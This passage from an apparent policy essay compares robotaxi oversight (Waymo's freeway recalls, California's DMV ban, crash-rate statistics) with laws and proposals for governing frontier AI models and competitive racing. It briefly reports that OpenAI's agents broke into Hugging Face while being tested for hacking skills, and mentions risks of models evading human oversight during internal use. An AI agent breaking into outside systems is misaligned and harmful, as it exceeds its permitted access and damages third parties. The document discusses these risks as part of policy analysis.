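*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) describes an experiment in which Schwerter showed participants what a peer had earned. The amounts were fixed in advance, so participants could not have fallen behind by being careful. Those who saw higher earnings took more risk. This is cleaner support for lesson 1, although seeing a peer earn more is not the same as losing a race.

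Whether a gamble helps a follower depends partly on what the leader does. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two contestants who chose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. Risk-taking depended on the size of any lead and on how correlated the risky strategies' outcomes were, and participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted. If the gambles succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its position by copying the follower's gamble. Two AI developers that bet on the same training method could be in this situation, and the leader would then take the same reckless risks as the follower.

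Leaders may also be drawn to a different kind of risk. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes an investment experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which participants knew how they ranked. Followers moved towards assets with a small chance of a large gain, and leaders towards those with a small chance of a large loss. A leading AI developer that keeps releasing profitable models, each with a slight chance of disaster, would resemble those leaders. Lesson 1 does not cover this danger because it is about risks taken by companies that are behind.

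Followers can also keep up the pressure for longer than theory predicts. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model of companies racing for a patent. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. The test measured investment rather than risk-taking, but a follower that stays in the race can still push the leader to cut corners, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

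Results from professional competition are less favourable to lesson 1. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* uses a contest between professional teams to test whether those who are behind take more risk in the final stage because they have nothing to lose, and finds no evidence that they do. Professionals competing for real prizes are arguably closer to companies than volunteers playing for a few pounds, though a two-stage tournament is still much simpler than a market.

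### What experts and AI employees report

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

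Competitive dynamics tied with two other risks for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval: 12.0 to 21.6 percent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments continued as they were, and 7 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell by a similar number of points, but it started at 21.5 percent, so the proportional drop was smaller. The experts may therefore see racing as relatively easy to fix. One expert suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it, since they all want to avoid an accident that would turn the public against the industry.

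These estimates are weaker evidence for lesson 1 than they may seem. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts were judging how much harm racing would do, not whether it makes companies careless. The definition also doesn't distinguish leaders from laggards. Only 68 of the experts claimed expertise in this risk, and nine of the whole panel said they worked for a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

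One expert predicted that AI companies would release models they knew were likely to do great harm. The expert wrote that car and chemical companies had behaved this way before, and that the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner might take everything.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so people at leading companies report the pressure too.

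They also have an interest in how the public sees the race, because blaming competition makes a company's own choices look less voluntary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording. The statement is about the difficulty of slowing down, and the signatories don't admit to skipping any particular precaution. Companies can also sometimes pause despite the pressure. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

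Neither the Delphi study nor the employees' statement covers robotaxi companies, so they can't show whether AI developers feel more pressure than robotaxi companies do.

### How well lesson 1 holds in each race

For robotaxis, lesson 1 is plausible, but this evidence gives it little direct support. Schwerter's result suggests that people take more risk when they see others doing better, but the professional teams didn't follow that pattern. The case for it therefore depends more on what companies did, such as Cruise's pursuit of its growth targets. The 2026 experiment gives regulators some reason not to rely on private harm alone to keep a trailing company careful.

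The evidence that competition puts pressure on every frontier AI company is stronger than the evidence that laggards take the most risk. The employees' statement comes partly from people at leading companies, and the clearest pattern in the 2026 experiment was that players copied a rival who chose Unsafe. Regulators who watched only the trailing companies could therefore miss a leader that cuts corners because it thinks a rival is doing the same.

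## Who can stop a deployment: permits for robotaxis and the law on AI models

Spotting a careless company does little good unless somebody has the power to stop it. According to lesson 2, an authority that can narrow or withdraw a company's permission can act before anyone dies. Robotaxis seem the natural example, because their operators often need permission before they drive. In California and Texas, two of the largest markets, the state decides whether robotaxis can operate, not each city as people tend to assume. A city that dislikes them usually can't keep them out.

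### Two permits from one state

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The first, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), decides whether the cars may drive. Under the rules described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and must complete 50,000 miles in each phase before it can apply to offer a commercial service with ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

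The detailed rules are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8*. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case, and it approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The fee is only $3,275, so the main expense is testing. Few companies get through all the stages. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and three have received one to deploy without a driver. One company, Cruise, has lost its deployment permit.

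A deployment permit covers particular places and ways of driving. The company needs new approval from the DMV, and normally another 25,000 test miles, before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, changes its hours, adds a car model or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The company also certifies that it will update its software as safety requires, but it can usually do so without further approval.

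The second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates companies that carry paying passengers, and its approval is separate from the DMV's. In November 2025 the DMV expanded the area where Waymo could drive, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A status certificate from CPUC (2026) describes Waymo's request for approval of its passenger safety plan for areas the DMV had already cleared. Waymo had to supply more information about how it stops unaccompanied children from riding and how it protects passengers when the service breaks down.

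### What a city can refuse

A California city cannot refuse a robotaxi deployment, but the company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads its cars will use, the starting date and the hours of operation.

Cities can object to the state, but they have had little success. In 2024 the commission put a Waymo expansion on hold after several San Francisco agencies protested. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the commission approved the expansion the following month, with immediate effect. The commission turned down a request from Los Angeles's transport department for hearings on disputed facts, and declined to wait for a bill that would have given cities more power. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Dave Cortese, a state senator from the San José area, was still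 complaining about the lack of local control when Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025.

Under rules new this year, local officials can respond to an emergency by declaring a temporary zone that robotaxis may not enter. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the zone within two minutes of receiving the officials' message. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. A city has more control over property it owns. Waymo needed permission from San Francisco International Airport, which the city owns, to pick up passengers there. New York City, by contrast, issued Waymo a city permit for testing in 2025.

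### Texas and the federal government

Texas cities have even less say. The 2017 state law that allowed driverless vehicles also barred cities from regulating how they operate. Companies needed no special permission from the state either until a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, required them to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before running a commercial driverless service. A company mostly certifies its own compliance, declaring, for instance, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. The department can suspend or revoke the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas therefore checks much less than California before a service starts, but it too can stop one afterwards.

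Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before they reach the road. A vehicle that can't meet the standards, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. The main federal tool after vehicles are on the road is the recall, a formal correction of a safety defect. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update.

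Recall law is better suited to cars that a manufacturer sells than to cars it keeps. In a letter to Waymo about an earlier recall, NHTSA pointed out that a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle with a reported defect until it has fixed it. This matters less to Waymo than to an ordinary carmaker, because Waymo owns its fleet and sells rides. In California, however, the company must send the DMV its federal defect report on the day it files it, and the DMV can then immediately suspend permission for any vehicle with an open recall of its driving software.

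### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first failures that led to a recall came five months later. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and the same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

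On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger, described a ride that month in which the car sped up as it approached a construction site and police chased it. He recalled telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo," according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

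Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on a freeway without a human. Waymo began updating the software remotely on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driving itself had the new version. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one.

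Accounts differ on when the cars returned. According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives the same date for Phoenix, the first city to regain the service. Waymo may have spent the weeks in between driving on freeways without paying passengers. In September it added freeway rides in Austin.

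The fix didn't work. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from 1 October onwards. On 5 November, three of them drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo restricted its freeway operations on 6 November to avoid closures, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had coned off.

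On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, whether for passengers or for testing, because repeated entries into active construction zones made them an "imminent hazard". Waymo could still test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continued. The order became public on 17 November.

The finding of an imminent hazard allowed the DMV to act at once, without the 30 days' notice it must normally give before restricting a permit. In such cases, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, and to have it lifted, the company must show how it has corrected the problem.

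Waymo went further than the order required and stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in all five markets that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished that update (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, 617 more than in June.

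### Acting before anyone is hurt

Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the freeway closures. The DMV therefore acted on a danger it could foresee, as expected from lesson 2. Road workers were present in the zones that the cars kept entering, and the DMV could act before a car hit one.

But it didn't act at the first opportunity. According to Waymo, its cars had driven into closed freeway zones at least 24 times since April. Any of those entries could have killed someone, so luck, as well as regulation, helps explain why no one was hurt.

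The DMV had also only recently gained the power to impose such a targeted restriction, through rules adopted on 28 April. In 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended all of that company's driverless permits. Under the new rules, it could stop only the part of Waymo's service that worried it. This probably made it easier to act, because a regulator has good reason to hesitate when its only option is to shut down a whole company.

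The restriction still limits what robotaxis can earn. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expected it to matter most for airport trips, which he considers a large part of robotaxis' potential revenue.

The order also changed who decides when the cars can return. The recall report attributes the May restriction to Waymo's own committee and doesn't mention state approval for the return to freeways. Waymo's permit already covered freeways, so the rules for new types of road didn't require a new application. After the November order, the DMV has to be satisfied before the cars can return. A voluntary pause can protect people just as well while it lasts, but it leaves the decision about whether the problem is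 fixed to a company that wants to resume business.

The recalls were slower in this case and less reliable. Waymo filed the November freeway recall eight days after California's order, and a recall doesn't guarantee that an update works. In November NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles were still passing stopped school buses, a fault the company had tried to fix with new software in late 2025. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed that fix.

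### A local permit and shared software

California's order applied only within the state, but cars elsewhere ran the same faulty software. Cars in Phoenix had driven into construction zones a month before cars in the Bay Area did, and the June recall treated both as one defect. Every car with that driving system could have made the same mistake on any freeway with roadworks.

Local permission limited where the fault could do harm. Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, so cars elsewhere had little chance to enter a closed freeway lane. But the permits didn't confine the fault to one state. California couldn't protect road workers in Arizona, Florida or Texas, who depended on Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides there too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) quotes the company as saying it paused the rides to evaluate its performance.

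Waymo had practical reasons to stop everywhere. Its cars shared the defect, it was about to report it to the federal regulator, and a death in Phoenix would have been hard to explain a week after California's warning. A company with less to lose, or one that disagreed with California, might have kept operating in the other states.

This weakens one of the claimed differences between robotaxis and AI models. Both depend on software that a company can copy to every place it serves, and a robotaxi company can spread a bad update about as quickly as a good one. But the harm a robotaxi does is local, so keeping it off a California freeway protects the people it would have endangered there. Someone can use an AI model in one country to attack computers in another, so a country that blocks the model at home may still suffer the attack.

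### What the law can do about an AI model

The closest equivalent to the DMV's order is a power that the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, has had since August 2026. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

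The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. But the Commission can demand information and access to the model, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the main duties for those models.

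California regulates AI models much more lightly than robotaxis. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law gives no agency the power to refuse a release or order a model out of service, although the state can keep a Waymo off Interstate 280.

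New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard much like the one California's DMV applies to cars. The final version dropped that prohibition.

At the federal level, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements in 2024 that let a government institute test their models before and after release but gave it no power to block them. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

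| Law or agreement | Before release | After release | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties to notify, test and reduce risk, but no approval | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Covers risks from developing a model that reaches the market; weak if the model never does |
| California's SB 53 | Public plan and report, but no approval | Incident reports and fines | Developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
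| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public safety plan, but no approval | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines | Relies mainly on the developer's own plan |
| Federal testing agreements of 2024 | Voluntary tests | Voluntary tests | Only as far as a company grants access |
| White House accord of 2026 | Voluntary controls and audit | Voluntary controls and audit | The controls could cover it, but nobody can enforce them |

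None of these lets an authority block a model before release, the way a robotaxi regulator can block a deployment. The EU can act afterwards, which may be enough for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once, just as Waymo updated its whole fleet within two weeks. Acting afterwards isn't enough for a model with open weights, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

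### Harm before release

Even if a government required a permit for every release, the requirement would not cover harm that a model caused while its developer was training, testing or using it internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills, before they would have needed a permit for public release.

Robotaxi rules avoid much of this problem because they cover testing as well as commercial service. In California, a company needs a permit to test even a car with a safety driver on public roads, and the November order restricted Waymo's driverless testing too. The authorities know that testing endangers outsiders because it takes place on public streets. AI developers train their models in private data centres, so their work looks more like testing a car on a closed track. That comparison no longer holds once a model can use the internet, because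 it can then affect other people's computers before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

Requiring a permit only for release could also encourage developers to keep their best models private for longer, because a model, unlike a robotaxi, is useful to its owner before release. The delay would give developers more time to hide their progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

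California's SB 53 addresses part of this gap. The largest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, every three months by default. These disclosures could alert officials to a problem, but they rely on the developer's own account and give officials no power to stop the work.

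The EU's AI Act covers internal deployment less directly. Developers must consider risks while they build a model, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. A developer that never sells its most dangerous model might therefore avoid the strictest duties.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's November 2026 proposals would still give the government the power to block releases, as he called for in June. They add two measures that would apply inside the companies. Outside evaluators would work within a developer, and a developer would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

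A power to block releases resembles the DMV's permit, but it would apply only when a company wants to release something. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and internal use, much as a safety driver sees what a test car does before the public rides in it. They would need the right to report to the government, and probably some protection from the company they were watching, or they could end up with little influence. The waiting period is the only one of the three measures that would directly slow the use of AI to build better AI. It would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model could influence the next one.

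One objection is that such rules favour incumbents. A large company can more easily pay for evaluators and lawyers and withstand months of delay than a newcomer can, and it may help write the standards. The objection has some merit, and Amodei's own company is one of those incumbents. A waiting period could keep the leaders ahead if a challenger had to pause just when its new model would have helped it catch up.

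How much a permit requirement would favor the leading AI companies depends on its design. Amodei's June proposal applied only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies but not a well-funded challenger. The waiting period would also slow the leaders, since they have the models that are most useful for building successors. California's robotaxi permits offer limited evidence on whether permits reduce competition. Only a few companies have reached the final stage, but driving without a human is so difficult that the number might be small even without permits.

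Exempting challengers would also be dangerous. As in Gan's model, a limit that binds only some developers would reduce risk much less than one that binds all of them. If lesson 1 is even partly right, a developer that is behind is a poor candidate for lighter rules. Public funding for evaluators would reduce the burden on newcomers without excusing them from the tests.

### When the power to withdraw permission works

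Lesson 2 holds up well for robotaxis. California stopped a dangerous practice before it injured anyone, without shutting down the rest of Waymo's service. The DMV needed a clear legal standard and the power to act at once, and because the cars drive on public roads, it could check whether Waymo complied. The DMV still depended on Waymo to protect people in other states.

The lesson carries over in part to AI models that stay on their developers' servers. These models are at least as easy to withdraw as a robotaxi fleet, so the main obstacle in the United States is the lack of legal power to order a withdrawal. The EU has that power, but an order that applied only in Europe would protect Europeans less than California's order protected Californians. For equal protection, either the developer would have to restrict the model everywhere, as Waymo did with its freeway rides, or other governments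 would have to issue similar orders.

Only a decision made before publication can stop the deployment of an open-weight model. To control internal deployment, a government would have to copy the robotaxi testing permit and decide which kinds of training and internal use are risky enough to need one.

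## How harm is noticed and counted

An authority can withdraw permission for a dangerous product only if it learns of the danger. Waymo's freeway errors were easy to notice because road crews were working in the closed lanes. But such sightings can't show whether robotaxis hurt people more often than human drivers do. Lesson 4 is therefore to measure harm relative to exposure and compare that rate with a human baseline.

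Raw counts can mislead when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data also found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

### How a crash becomes a rate

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on, or within 30 seconds after it was on. At first this covered almost any contact, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. In June 2025 the agency moved the thresholds closer to those for police reports. Human drivers report much less. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s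 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing the two sets of records directly would therefore make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, tried to make the comparison fair. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered only 977 separate incidents because many were duplicates. The team dropped incidents that weren't real crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a human was driving, which left 736. They read the company's description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo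 cars with no human driver.

Calculating a rate from those crashes requires mileage, which federal rules don't oblige companies to report. Waymo publishes its driverless miles, but its competitors publish little or nothing, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Their human baseline came from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They excluded freeway crashes because Waymo had no driverless cars on freeways at the time.

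Collision Repair Mag reports the resulting counts as 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million miles and 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 percent. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there.

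### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It uses methods that the company's researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a study of 56.7 million miles. The human baseline comes from the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Like the IIHS study, the comparison counts every crash regardless of who was at fault.

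The table adds approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated by treating the Waymo crashes as random counts and the human rates as exact. Treating the human rates as exact makes little difference because human drivers cover so many more miles.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
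| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and it labels the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If ten unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to about 78 percent.

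Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 percent.

In San Francisco, the choice of outcome and baseline can greatly change the estimated safety benefit. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, whereas IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The two studies also cover different years. Waymo's weighting puts the human injury rate in San Francisco at more than three times the rate in Phoenix, because dense districts have more crashes. Both studies found fewer crashes, but the exact percentage for one city is not very reliable.

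### What the critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said that Waymo controlled what it released and that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo answered that it publishes its crash and location data. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly meets Liu's objection because outsiders chose the method and judged the crashes. But they still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' descriptions of the crashes.

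Those descriptions can leave out important facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,450 crashes from every company that reports to NHTSA, then checked the results against separate fields in the same reports. Among crashes whose reports named a police agency, the model classified 46 percent as too minor to report to police, because the description never mentioned the police. The descriptions also affected which vehicle appeared to have hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven.

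This problem affected Teoh and colleagues' count less, because they treated a crash as reportable whenever the federal data noted an airbag deployment. Even if the descriptions had hidden half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate of such crashes would still have been 37 percent below the human rate.

Empty cars are a more serious complication. Philip Koopman told Zipper that robotaxis should do about a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, just because they carry fewer people. A robotaxi has one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty, whereas a taxi always has a driver and has a passenger half the time. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. Among robotaxis with someone inside, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

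Jang measured how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, so this result doesn't remove 42 percent of Waymo's advantage per mile. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injuries have. Empty seats may well prevent some injuries, but they can't explain why far fewer crashes are severe enough to set off an airbag.

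Critics also object to the human baseline. Liu pointed out that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both comparisons exclude human freeway driving, so they are fairer than he implied, but they provide little evidence of how safe Waymo is on freeways. The baseline also includes old cars and drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90 percent lower than those for recent models, so the age of human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

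### Software that changes every few weeks

A human driver with a good record will probably drive much the same way next month, but a robotaxi fleet may be running new software by then. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight, and that companies should start counting again from zero after a major change. Waymo says it tests every major update thoroughly, and that splitting its miles by software version would leave too few in each group for reliable statistics.

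Koopman's proposal is practical for injuries but not for deaths. Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week when it published its figures for 170 million miles. That much driving would produce about 15 injury crashes a week at the human rate and about three at Waymo's average. If an update made the whole fleet drive no better than people, the change would show up within a week or two. Showing that new software causes fewer serious injuries would take at least three and a half weeks, even if none occurred. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year.

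An average can also hide a mistake that the cars keep making. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (summer 2026) that the goal should be zero repeated failures rather than zero accidents. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged her when it tried to pull over. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along five parked cars. In the federal data, Bauranov found more cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting something, as well as cases of passengers opening doors into traffic and cars passing stopped school buses.

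These repeated faults are consistent with the lower crash rates, because a fleet can avoid most of the crashes that people cause and still make mistakes that few people would make. The crash rate helps a city decide whether to welcome robotaxis, and a regulator can use a list of repeated faults to see what the companies have failed to fix. Bauranov wants NHTSA to be able to order every company to test for a dangerous fault once it appears in one company's cars, as the Federal Aviation Administration can do with airlines.

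### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles of driving give little evidence of how often they occur. In a 2016 paper, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that showing reliability through driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* reproduces the paper's abstract.

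The calculation is simplest when nobody has died. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which is 5 percent when rn is about 3. After a fleet has driven n miles without a death, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below about 3/n per mile.

Zipper puts the American road death rate at about one per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. At that rate, a company needs about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. Bauranov gives a lower rate of 1.1 for 2025, which raises the requirement to about 272 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of that.

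Zipper counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by the time the company had driven about 127 million miles, and noted that Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Each death raises the number of miles needed to show that the cars are safe.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.25 per 100 million | Miles needed if it is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million | 272 million |
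| 1 | 380 million | 431 million |
| 2 | 504 million | 572 million |
| 3 | 620 million | 705 million |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same two deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counted two deaths in 127 million miles and told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than the average American driver's. By February 2026, Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths, and Bauranov called its record somewhat better than that of human drivers. Two deaths in 200 million miles are compatible with a true rate between about 0.12 and 3.6 per 100 million miles, so judging by deaths alone, Waymo's cars could be anywhere from nine times safer than human drivers to three times more dangerous.

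Raifman's comparison is also unfair to Waymo in one respect. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, but his method counts a death against Waymo whenever one of its cars was involved. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. On the other hand, the national rate includes fast roads that Waymo has mostly avoided, which may make Waymo look better than it should.

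Proving a small improvement takes far longer. If robotaxis had a death rate 20 percent below the human rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, showing it with 95 percent confidence would take around 5 billion miles. By then, about 43 people would have died, compared with 54 if humans had driven the same distance. Koopman's estimate that a clear comparison needs 2 billion miles is therefore reasonable. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

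Simulation could provide an earlier answer. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent tester put the driving software in simulated traffic where dangerous events happen much more often than in real life. If the simulation makes a sudden cut-in a thousand times more common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The tester can then estimate the real crash rate without billions of miles of driving, if the simulated traffic is realistic.

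Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But the test uses only crashes that people caused, so it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### What robotaxi records miss

Robotaxi harm is easier to see than most AI harm, but crash records miss some of the danger. The freeway errors that led to California's ban don't count toward Waymo's crash rate because, according to the company, none caused a collision.

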